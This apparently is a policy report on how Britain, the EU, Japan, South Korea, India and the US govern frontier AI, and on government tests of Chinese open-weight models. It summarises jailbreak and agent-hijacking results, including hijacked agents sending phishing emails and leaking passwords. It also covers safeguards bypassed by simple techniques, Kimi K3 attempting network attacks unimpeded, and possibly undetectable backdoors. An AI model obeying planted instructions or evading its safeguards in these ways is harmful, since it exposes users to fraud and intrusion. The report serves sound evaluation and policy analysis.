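Rising cyberattacks led the British government to revive AI legislation in a narrower form in autumn 2026. *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported in September that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that posed serious risks to national security. On 19 October, ministers tabled an AI amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which sets security rules for essential services such as energy, water and health.

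Commentators disagree about how far the amendment goes. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes a way of learning from AI-related cyber incidents, with secondary legislation and a consultation to follow. Smith (2026), in the critical opinion piece *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads the clause as a power to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make them test their models and punish those that refuse. Even on that reading, a developer would be covered as a critical supplier because an energy company or data centre used its model. The power therefore seems unlikely to cover a new model before any essential service has adopted it, which is when pre-release testing matters.

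The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026), but the bill was still not law on 30 November. That day, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a committee of MPs that the bill does not fully address the wider challenges of AI. He indicated that agreement on international principles should come before a dedicated AI bill. The government has set no timetable for an AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

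*Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026 by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, identified ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. The gaps include that the government has no legal right to access models and no power to halt a deployment, that companies don't have to report incidents, and that their safety claims are not independently verified. The committee also found no definition of how much risk is acceptable, so even a minister with the power to stop a release would have no agreed point at which to use it.

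### What British ministers do with a bad result

UK AISI can report a serious problem to the developer and to ministers, but the committee pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when the institute and the company disagree about safety. In an October speech summarised in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), Narayan urged companies not to release a system if they "cannot adequately control the risks", but he had no power to order them to withhold it.

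In Britain, conflicts between safety and growth now go to Prime Minister Burnham. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) announced that he would chair a Cabinet committee on AI to "unlock the opportunities of AI while managing it safely". The committee's first decisions will show how he weighs safety against growth.

Some evidence already suggests that the institute can change a prime minister's priorities. Burnham read MPs part of its November letter, including its belief, held with high uncertainty, that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". He then set out four principles: human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and the use of AI for good. According to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), he attributed this intervention to the institute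 and to conversations with AI companies and other leaders.

The letter therefore changed what Britain will ask of other countries. Burnham wants the G20 group of large economies to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety at its summit in November 2027, though he accepted that governments might have to act sooner. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, raised a more immediate problem. He told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence on how it used AI to keep AI safe. British law does not stop companies from editing the findings of independent checks, which makes those checks much less useful.

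### The European Union's binding duties

The European Commission also has a growth plan, the AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025, which covers computing infrastructure, data, skills, wider use of AI and simpler regulation. The Commission aims to mobilise €200 billion of public and private investment, including €20 billion for up to five "gigafactories", very large data centres for training models. By contrast, in 2025 the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises the most capable models, sought about €9 million of outside technical help with evaluating their risks. Comparing these figures somewhat overstates the priority given to growth, since the €200 billion is a target that depends heavily on private investors, and testing costs much less than building data centres.

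What distinguishes the European Union from the other governments is its AI Act, adopted in 2024. Since August 2025, companies that offer general-purpose models in the Union have had to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes such risk when a developer has used more than 10²⁵ operations to train a model, and the Commission can also designate models below that line. The developer must then:

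- notify the Commission;
- evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find its weaknesses;
- assess and reduce the systemic risks;
- report serious incidents;
- protect the model against theft and tampering.

The developer evaluates its own model, but the AI Office can check the evaluation. If, for example, a panel of independent scientists warns the Office that a model gives real help with cyberattacks, the Office can ask for the developer's documents and test results. If these are not enough, it can run its own evaluation or appoint outside experts, and it can require access to the model. If that evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern, the Commission can ask the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it. The Office may first discuss the problem with the developer, and the Commission can make any resulting promises legally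 binding. A developer that refuses access or ignores a demand faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

EU law defines how a test result can lead to a legal consequence, which neither US nor British law does. But developers do not need a licence before releasing a model, so the Commission will often be acting on one that is already on sale. A recall also does little about copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. The Commission has had enforcement powers over these models only since 2 August 2026, too recently to have a track record.

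The Commission has mixed motives, like the American and British governments. Its AI Office both promotes European AI and enforces the rules. But the Commission can probably be strict with frontier models more easily than the American government can, because most of the companies that develop them are not European.

### The digital omnibus

The EU has been softer on the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, which affect many more European companies. These rules cover particular uses of AI in areas such as employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Developers of these systems must manage risks, keep records and provide for human oversight. Most of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026.

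In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay as part of a wider "digital omnibus" of simplified rules. The amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline. Stand-alone high-risk systems now have until 2 December 2027, and high-risk systems embedded in products have until 2 August 2028, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. The delay is 16 months for the first group and a year for the second.

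Competitiveness was one reason. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) lists the law's aims as simplification, a lighter regulatory burden and fixing acknowledged implementation problems. The most pressing problem was that the technical standards were not ready. Companies would have had to meet requirements on matters such as accuracy or risk management without the documents that translate them into engineering practice. Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that this made businesses worried about the August deadline.

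This safety rule was delayed for the sake of business, but some of the delay saved companies money without removing much protection. When a rule has no standards, following it is expensive because each company has to guess what will satisfy the regulator, and the guessing doesn't make anybody safer. The rest of the delay leaves job applicants, borrowers and others waiting longer for safeguards against faulty systems.

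Lawmakers also added prohibitions on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, which took effect on 2 December 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator AKOS. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the omnibus also expands the AI Office's enforcement role. Lawmakers postponed rules on high-risk uses of AI but kept the duties on general-purpose models in place.

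### Japan, South Korea and India

Japan's AI Promotion Act, in full effect since September 2025, carries no penalties. It makes the government responsible for supporting AI research and use, and companies are expected to cooperate with official policy. The government can investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and then issue guidance or advice. Under the Act, it cannot fine a developer or stop a release, although existing laws, including those on privacy and copyright, still apply.

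In Japan, a headquarters chaired by the Prime Minister and including the whole Cabinet directs AI policy, so it would also settle disputes between safety and growth. In its first basic plan, in December 2025, the Cabinet aimed to make Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI, and presented trustworthiness as a Japanese strength. Japan's AI Safety Institute, set up in February 2024 within a government technology agency, publishes guides to evaluation and to red-teaming (attacking a system to find its flaws). The plan called for a much larger staff, but the institute still has no authority over developers. Public support for industry is far larger. In 2024 the government set out more than ¥10 trillion of it for chips and AI by fiscal year 2030.

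South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, combines industrial support with enforceable duties. It requires companies to tell users when they are dealing with generative AI, and sets further duties for "high-impact" uses in fields such as health care and hiring. Developers of the largest models must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, and set up a system for responding to incidents. The implementing decree applies these safety duties to models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. Both thresholds are proxies for capability, since a developer with more efficient methods can build an equally capable model with less compute. Executive Order 14409 avoids this problem by measuring capabilities directly, but it does so only for cyber capabilities.

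If a Korean developer breaks the safety duties, the Ministry of Science and ICT can investigate and order it to stop or correct the violation. The ministry can fine a developer that ignores the order up to 30 million won, or roughly $20,000. That sum is too small to matter much to a large AI company, so the order and the publicity around it matter more. The ministry also promised to wait at least a year before imposing fines, to give companies time to adapt. This grace period is a second example of a government easing a rule to benefit industry, though the duties themselves took effect on time.

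The same ministry promotes the AI industry, and a committee under the President sets overall strategy. The government proposed spending 10.1 trillion won on AI in 2026, about three times the previous year's amount. The Korean AI Safety Institute opened in November 2024 inside a state electronics research institute. It evaluates risks and supports companies, but the ministry holds the power to issue orders.

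India has no general AI law. The AI Governance Guidelines that its technology ministry published in November 2025 rely on existing legislation, voluntary commitments and targeted amendments to fill gaps in the law. The government has used such amendments against deepfakes, with binding rules on labelling synthetic media that took effect in February 2026. The guidelines address conflicts between safety and growth through a principle called "Innovation over Restraint", which gives responsible innovation priority over caution, other things being equal.

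India's budget follows the same order of priorities. The IndiaAI Mission, which the Cabinet approved in 2024, has about 10,372 crore rupees (then around $1.25 billion) over five years. Computing capacity gets 4,563 crore, and the "Safe and Trusted AI" programme gets 20.46 crore, or 0.2% of the total. The IndiaAI Safety Institute, announced in January 2025, works through a network of universities and other partners. Under the guidelines, it does research, develops tests and advises the government, so a bad test result would lead only to advice unless an existing law had also been broken.

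### How much safety rules cost

If binding rules seriously hurt competitiveness, companies should hold back more products from places with such rules. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers delayed or withheld 11% of model releases in the European Union and 7% in Britain, compared with the United States. Smith blames regulatory friction for the British delays.

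But Britain has no frontier AI law, so its 7% probably has other causes, perhaps data protection and online safety rules, or companies' commercial priorities. If Britain is a fair baseline, everything specific to the European Union, including the AI Act, accounts for about four percentage points. This is a real but small disadvantage for a European company whose American competitor gets a new model first. The count does not measure how long the delays lasted or how important the missing models were.

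Late access can also make a country less safe. In October the British government said two pilots with frontier models had helped find and fix more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities in its systems. A hospital or ministry that gets such a model months after attackers do is worse protected, even if the model was carefully tested in the meantime. The trade-off here is between two kinds of safety: knowing more about a model before its release and using it sooner for defence.

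The cost also depends on whom a rule affects. European high-risk duties apply to thousands of ordinary businesses, many of which have no specialist staff, and lawmakers made concessions on them. Tests of frontier models affect a handful of very rich companies that already run similar tests. Lawmakers can therefore be lenient with ordinary businesses and strict with frontier developers, as the European Union now is, without giving up much growth.

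### Safety assurance as an industry

British politicians go further and argue that checking AI can be a business. AI assurance means testing, auditing or certifying AI systems so that buyers, insurers and regulators can rely on claims about them. The business committee sees Britain as a potential world leader in exporting it, which would bring in money and give the country influence over how AI develops. In October the government made a similar case for AI verification, which means checking whether a developer's account of how it built and tested a system is true. The government promised details of its support in the coming months.

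The idea suits Britain, which has no general-purpose developer to compete with OpenAI or Google but does have UK AISI, good universities and a long history of selling professional services. *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI*, a 2024 DSIT market study, counted 524 companies supplying AI assurance in Britain. They employed more than 12,000 people and contributed about £1 billion to the economy. The department thought the market could exceed £6.5 billion by 2035 with the right support, and in 2025 it announced an £11 million innovation fund for the sector.

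Only 84 of the 524 companies specialised in AI assurance, and the rest included consultancies and developers that offered it alongside other services. The 2035 figure is a projection by the department responsible for promoting the industry. The business committee's larger numbers are weaker support still. The committee used an OECD estimate of AI's effect on productivity to calculate that AI could add up to £38 billion a year to British output. That calculation does not measure how much growth depends on testing, even if the committee is right that people will not adopt systems they distrust.

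A bigger problem is weak demand. Financial audit is a large industry partly because company law requires audits, but no British law requires frontier developers to buy outside safety assessments. The European postponement also hurts British assurance companies, since some of their likely customers now have another 16 months before they must show that a high-risk system complies. On this argument, regulation creates the market, so delaying a rule to help AI developers also takes business away from the companies that would check them.

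Assurance companies need independence too. Their reports are useful to a buyer only if the developer cannot suppress bad results, and the redactions Byrne described suggest that some developers can. A legal right of access like the European AI Office's would make British assurance more credible to foreign customers. This is an economic argument for the frontier bill, which ministers have so far put off.

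South Korea has made a more modest industrial case. When its institute opened, its director, Kim Myung-joo, described it as a partner that would help companies remove risks holding back their sales abroad. The gain would come from better Korean products, so it does not depend on anyone paying for assurance as a separate service. This is more plausible than a multibillion-pound export market, though the Korean government has not put a figure on the gain.

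The table gives the answers to the four questions. For Japan, South Korea and India, it lists laws, plans and budgets as their governments adopted or announced them between 2024 and early 2026.

| Government | What binds frontier developers | Public money for safety and for growth | Who decides in a conflict | If a model tests badly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | No frontier AI law; cyber bill not yet passed on 30 November 2026 | £415m of an itemised £621m for security in October 2026, including £120m for UK AISI; £60m for the Sovereign AI Fund | The Prime Minister, through a Cabinet committee | UK AISI informs the developer and ministers; the developer decides on release |
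| European Union | AI Act duties to evaluate models, reduce risks and report incidents | About €9m for outside help with evaluations; €200bn investment target, public and private | The Commission on individual models; Parliament and member states on the rules | The Commission can demand fixes, restriction or recall, and fine the developer |
| Japan | A duty to cooperate, without penalties | Small testing institute; more than ¥10tn for chips and AI by fiscal 2030 | A headquarters chaired by the Prime Minister | Guidance or advice |
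| South Korea | Risk-management duties above 10²⁶ training operations | 10.1tn won proposed for AI in 2026, mostly for growth | The science ministry, under a presidential committee's strategy | The ministry can order corrections if the developer has broken its duties; fines up to 30m won |
| India | No general AI law; specific rules on synthetic media | 20.46 crore rupees of 10,372 crore for safe and trusted AI | The government, with a stated preference for innovation | Advice, unless the model breaks an existing law |
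| United States | No federal testing law; Executive Order 14409 is voluntary | $10m a year for CAISI's successor; no set budget for the Action Plan's safety research | The White House, case by case | No power to block under the order, though officials have restricted Anthropic's models |

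## Testing a rival's models

American officials can examine an unreleased American model only if its developer agrees. Most of the leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so officials can download and test those models without permission. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has tested Chinese models this way since 2025, under the part of its mandate that covers adversaries' AI, and publishes the results.

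People who defend computer networks need these results to judge how soon a dangerous skill will appear in a model that nobody can withdraw. The Commerce Department wants them to help persuade customers at home and abroad to choose American AI. CAISI has often served both purposes in the same document, and most objections to its tests arise from that combination.

### How CAISI runs a test

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes the method most fully. Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu AI, released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and ran them on its own cloud servers instead of using Z.ai's online service. It then reproduced Z.ai's published scores on two tests, so a set-up mistake is unlikely to explain poor results on other tests. The weights of the leading American models are secret, so CAISI queried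 those models over the internet.

Across the series CAISI has measured five things, though not all of them every time:

- capability, using benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a score), some of them private so that developers cannot train on the answers;
- cost, meaning the total expense of finishing a task, which can differ a good deal from the listed price;
- resistance to misuse, both by "jailbreaking", where a user words a request so as to get round the model's refusals, and by "hijacking", where an attacker plants instructions in an email or document that an AI agent reads while working for someone else;
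- political bias, scored by how often answers agree with Chinese Communist Party talking points;
- adoption, mostly judged by downloads.

Developers of closed American models train them to refuse some requests and add filters that monitor for dangerous use. CAISI used versions of the American models without these filters for the GLM-5.2 capability tests, and with them for the misuse tests. The Chinese models had no such filters in either case, because a company or criminal running downloaded weights would not have any.

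Tests with the filters off show the most that American models can do, and so what open models may be able to do some months later. But a criminal with an ordinary account gets the model with its filters on. Judging which model is more useful to a criminal today requires both sets of results, because the capability gap alone makes the Chinese model look safer than it is.

### The results, from DeepSeek to Kimi K3

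The series began with three models from DeepSeek, whose R1 had made Chinese open-weight models popular around the world in early 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, released that September, compared R1, an updated R1 and V3.1 with four American models on 19 benchmarks. The American models were OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and open-weight gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark and solved over 20% more software engineering and cyber tasks.

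The differences in security were much larger. Under a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on the American models to follow planted instructions. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away passwords. CAISI also found that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. Downloads of DeepSeek models had still grown by nearly 1,000% since January.

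Moonshot AI, another Beijing company, released Kimi K2 Thinking that November. CAISI judged it the most capable Chinese model at the time but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. It scored 50.5% on one cyber benchmark where GPT-5 scored 65.6%, though it narrowly beat GPT-5 on one of the two mathematics tests. In the test of political bias, its answers agreed with about 26% of Party talking points in Chinese but 7% in English, so an American company using it in English would see little of this bias. Few people were using the model. After a month, it had a tenth as many downloads as DeepSeek R1 had at the same age.

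CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier, the first estimate in the series that policymakers could easily repeat. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 was roughly level with American models only two months old. Most of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. On a public set of graduate-level science questions, V4 scored 90% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. The gap may be smaller on the public test because DeepSeek prepared its model for well-known tests, or because public tests have become too easy to separate good models from very good ones. Probably both are partly true, but the scores cannot show how much each contributes.

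V4 also cost less than GPT-5.4 mini, the American model CAISI chose for comparison, on five of seven benchmarks. Across the seven, its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more. Listed prices alone would not have shown which model cost less to run, because GPT-5.4 mini's price was less than half of V4's for fresh input but higher for output.

GLM-5.2 came next, with overall capabilities similar to those of an American model six months older. Its safety results were mixed. None of 31 publicly available hijacking attacks worked on it, and it refused most openly malicious cyber requests, even when CAISI used a jailbreak. But when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building an attack, without malicious framing, it never refused. It also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did, though fewer than other Chinese models.

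The joint British and American test of Moonshot's Kimi K3, published on 23 July 2026, was quicker and narrower. Moonshot had released the model a week earlier and had not yet published its weights, and the way the company hosted it limited what the testers could run. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) therefore relied mainly on two cyber tests. The first gives a model 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser and scores how far it gets towards a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, GLM-5.2 24.4%, and the leading American models an average of 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, which lets an attacker run any code on the target, while the American models reached it on an average of 20 flaws.

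The second test was a simulated company network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps, or about 20 hours for a human expert. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 and the best American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The network had no active defenders and contained a deliberate route in, so this shows only that the model can attack small, weakly protected networks on its own once somebody has given it initial access.

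Lutnick had also told CAISI to look for backdoors, and its main findings do not include one in any of these models. This is weak reassurance, because a model with a hidden trigger could behave normally on every benchmark.

### How testers estimate a gap in months

CAISI converts test scores into months in two stages. The first borrows item response theory from educational testing, where examiners use it to work out how able each student is and how hard each question is from the same set of exam papers. Models take the place of students. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the chance that the model solves the task is

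p = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ)).

The chance is one half when ability and difficulty are equal, and it rises as ability increases relative to difficulty. CAISI finds the values of θ and δ that best fit all the successes and failures at once. For the DeepSeek V4 estimate, it used 16 benchmarks and 35 models, and weighted five subject areas equally.

On the ability scale, each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 scored 800, a 460-point difference that multiplies the odds by about 14. GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed about 93% of the time on a task that V4 solves half the time.

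In the second stage, CAISI finds when the best American model was at about the same level. V4 matched GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI also draws a straight trend line through each country's record-setting models, so the estimate depends less on a single pair of releases.

Estimates of how many months Chinese models trail American ones are easy to misread. They cover only the skills tested, and the gap can differ between skills. GLM-5.2 was about six months behind overall but only four in cyber. The estimate for Kimi K3's overall cyber ability has a wide margin of error because it comes from one benchmark. The method also compares release dates, so a company that holds a model back for safety work looks slower than it is. CAISI's spring chart counted "publicly released" American models, while the July report also included test results for Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview.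 Including restricted models can widen the measured gap even when the Chinese models' abilities haven't changed.

The gap also grows by a month every month until the next Chinese release. The gap on the day of purchase matters to someone choosing a product, but the gap at release is more useful to a network defender, who needs the warning time.

### The British estimates for cyber tasks

UK AISI has published estimates, intended for defenders, of how far leading open-weight models trail the frontier on cyber. In July 2026, its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months AISI had measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

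The range of 4 to 7 months reflects two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, with difficulty levels from technically minded novice to expert with ten years' experience. At every level, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months earlier. The second was the simulated network attack, where GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model almost seven months older. The institute regarded the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. A model may also get stuck in a simulated attack because it loses track of a long plan, even if it has the hacking skill for the next step.

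The open models were much cheaper to run. One long attempt at the network attack cost about $85 with either of two Anthropic models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. For the price of one attempt with either Anthropic model, an attacker could make about 70 with V4. Repeated attempts help a lot with steps that a model completes occasionally, though not with steps it can never complete. A gap measured in months doesn't account for these extra attempts, so it probably understates how useful the cheap models are to criminals.

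Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that it matched Anthropic's model from June on three new simulated networks with stronger security. The gap was four months to the release, or five to the weights, and the institute concluded that it had broadly held. The level of skill available to everyone, however, had risen. OpenAI's newest models were well ahead by then. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two of them, with their cyber safeguards off, had completed the institute's hardest network in every finished run.

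Moonshot had announced in October that it had reduced the offensive cyber abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026). The model might have scored even higher without these curbs, but it still at least matched a leading American model from four months earlier.

| Tester and type of test | Chinese model | American model at a similar level | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
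| CAISI, overall | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | GPT-5 | about 8 months |
| CAISI, overall | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | about 6 months |
| CAISI, cyber | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Opus 4.6, February 2026 | about 4 months |
| UK AISI, short cyber tasks | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 5 months |
| UK AISI, short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
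| UK AISI, simulated network | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Opus 4.5, November 2025 | just under 7 months |
| UK AISI, new simulated networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro, October 2026 | Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 | 4 months, or 5 to the weights |

The two institutes matched GLM-5.2's cyber skills to the same American model, although they used largely different tasks. Because the institutes work together closely, an outside estimate is a useful check. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put the leading open-weight model 6 to 7 months behind on its own cyber index (Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). The cyber estimates suggest a gap of between four and seven months, but they differ too much to show whether it shrank or grew during 2026.

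Epoch AI's leading model was Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which several other testers have examined. Z.ai thought it so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company held back the weights for two weeks to strengthen the model's safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In September CAISI called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic also tested it and reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time.

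Anthropic sells a competing product, so its verdict on Z.ai's safeguards needs support from other sources. There is plenty of outside evidence on the model's capability. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 could complete 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular has recorded for an openly available model (AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026)). Japan's AI Safety Institute found that the model's ability to develop attack code was more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

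### The dispute over distillation

Part of the argument about the gap is over how Chinese developers have kept it so short. Critics accuse them of distilling American models without permission. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to imitate them. Companies routinely do this with their own models.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported that Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, has made this accusation against Moonshot. Researchers at Graphistry, a company that had tested GLM-5.2 on security tasks, suggested that Z.ai had copied from both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond to a request for comment, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). In November, two House committees wrote that federal investigations had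 found major Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to harvest American models' outputs. The committees concluded that much of China's apparent progress depends on this harvesting.

Benchmark scores can't establish whether one model was copied from another, because two models may also give similar answers if both were trained on the same public text. Records of suspicious accounts are better evidence, but the American companies hold them, and outsiders can't easily check them. Even good evidence of copying would not show how much of a model's ability came from it.

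The Decoder raised distillation as a possible reason for Kimi K3's weak cyber scores. This makes sense if the American models refused to write attacks for the accounts used for distillation, since Kimi K3 would then have learned general skills but seen few examples of attacks. The strong cyber results of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro a few months later make this explanation less convincing, unless the developers had found a way to get around the refusals.

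How much the United States would gain from stopping copying depends on how much Chinese developers rely on it. If they rely on it heavily, they can follow closely but would struggle to overtake, and American companies could widen the gap by policing their accounts better. If they could do nearly as well alone, better policing would achieve little and the gap could close altogether. The evidence so far shows that copying probably happens on a large scale, but not how much Chinese developers depend on it.

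### How officials have used the results

In a statement accompanying the first assessment, Lutnick said the results made it clear that "American AI dominates" and that DeepSeek's weakness showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI's findings on hijacking support a warning to companies that were thinking of building agents on DeepSeek's models, but not a warning about foreign AI in general, because the only foreign models CAISI had tested came from one Chinese developer.

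Fourteen months later, members of Congress used CAISI's work to argue nearly the opposite about capability. The House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party had spent seven months investigating American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The Select Committee on the CCP's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) announced the results on 20 November. In its foreword, the chairmen cited the finding that GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far, along with Anthropic's comparison of it to Mythos Preview. They concluded that nobody could still assume Chinese models were "safely six months behind" in critical areas such as cybersecurity.

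Lutnick had wanted Americans to stop using Chinese models because he thought they were too weak to rely on. The chairmen wanted the same thing, but argued that the models were too strong to ignore. Both arguments can be right, since a model that serves a business poorly can still be useful to a criminal. But the advice stayed the same when the finding behind it reversed, so the finding probably wasn't the reason for the advice.

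The committees' main cases were Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the companies were using Chinese models for customer assistance, coding and inventory. The chairmen compared this to rural phone networks' adoption of cheap Huawei equipment, which Congress later paid $5 billion to remove. They added that AI models are harder to trace than phone equipment because a company can adapt and rename a model and build it into other products.

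The House Homeland Security Committee grouped the recommendations under five headings:

- "Build the American Alternative", in response to a finding that the United States has no open-weight model that competes on both price and performance;
- "Know What Is Running", because much of the current use is hard to track;
- "Share Threat Information and Strengthen Defenses";
- "Impose Costs on Illicit Extraction", which is aimed at distillation;
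- "Set Durable Rules and Work with Allies".

These recommendations concern two dangers. One is that a Chinese model used inside an American company might leak data, follow an attacker's instructions or carry a hidden flaw. The other is that criminals might use a Chinese model to break into the company. Persuading DoorDash to switch models helps only with the first, because criminals could still use Chinese models. The chairmen put GLM-5.3's cyber score near the front of their argument, but that score is evidence of the second danger. CAISI's hijacking tests are more relevant to the first, and GLM-5.2 had done fairly well on them.

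The committees also cited a series of breaches at South Korean banks in September and October. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese-made hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. Another developer's model led the cyber tests that autumn. If the reports are right, attackers can already do serious damage to institutions with a model some way behind the best, and stronger defences matter more than the exact size of the gap.

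Other decisions are even less connected to the tests. In October the Department of Homeland Security banned DeepSeek technology from the IT systems of all federal civilian agencies (Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026)). By then Z.ai and Moonshot both had models with better cyber scores than any DeepSeek model that CAISI had assessed. A ban can reasonably depend on data security or vulnerability to hijacking instead of capability, and DeepSeek had done badly on hijacking a year before, but it had since replaced the models tested. A bill that advanced in Congress in September would promote American open models while publicising the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). The government would then be using security findings to promote American models.

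### Objections to the tests

The choice of comparison models can decide the result, particularly on cost. In September 2025 CAISI announced that DeepSeek lagged behind American models on cost, because one American model was 35% cheaper on average at similar performance. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* pointed out that CAISI had compared DeepSeek's V3.1 with a smaller American model. Matching models by performance is a sensible way to compare value for money, but a result for one American model doesn't support the announcement's claim that American models as a group cost less.

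CAISI's practice has since improved. For DeepSeek V4, it published its rule for selecting American models, which excluded those that performed significantly worse on public benchmarks or charged significantly more for each unit of text. Only GPT-5.4 mini was left. CAISI also fixed its set of benchmarks before seeing the results. The comparison favoured the Chinese model, and CAISI said so in its main findings. But the cost figures still count only tasks that both models solved, so they leave out money spent on failures, and the Kimi K3 assessment gave an average for leading American models without naming them.

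Another complaint is that the headlines help to sell American products. This is hard to deny for the first assessment, given its title and Lutnick's statement. It fits the later ones less well, since their titles are neutral and CAISI reported that V4 was cheap and that GLM-5.2 withstood hijacking. The best reply to a charge of bias is that UK AISI, which doesn't work for a department selling American AI, found nearly the same gap on cyber tasks. Since the weights are public, Z.ai or a university could also rerun any of the public benchmarks and expose a false score. Outsiders can't rerun the private benchmarks, where some of the largest gaps appear.

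Mixing safety findings with market claims is a more lasting problem. Download counts and prices don't indicate whether a model is dangerous, and agreement with Party talking points matters for a news service but hardly for a coding tool. When CAISI publishes these findings alongside its jailbreaking results, a foreign government has good reason to suspect the whole evaluation is about trade, and may ignore a warning it ought to heed. CAISI's mandate covers both subjects, so it can't drop either, but it could publish them separately. The Kimi K3 assessment, which dealt only with cyber capabilities and safeguards, shows this is practical.

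People also blame a model's nationality for problems that come from its open weights. CAISI acknowledges that anyone running an open-weight model can remove its safeguards, however well they resist jailbreaks, and the House committees estimate that this costs a few thousand dollars in computing. The same is true of American open-weight models, which the August 2026 vetting framework reportedly exempts.

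### Proposals to act on the results

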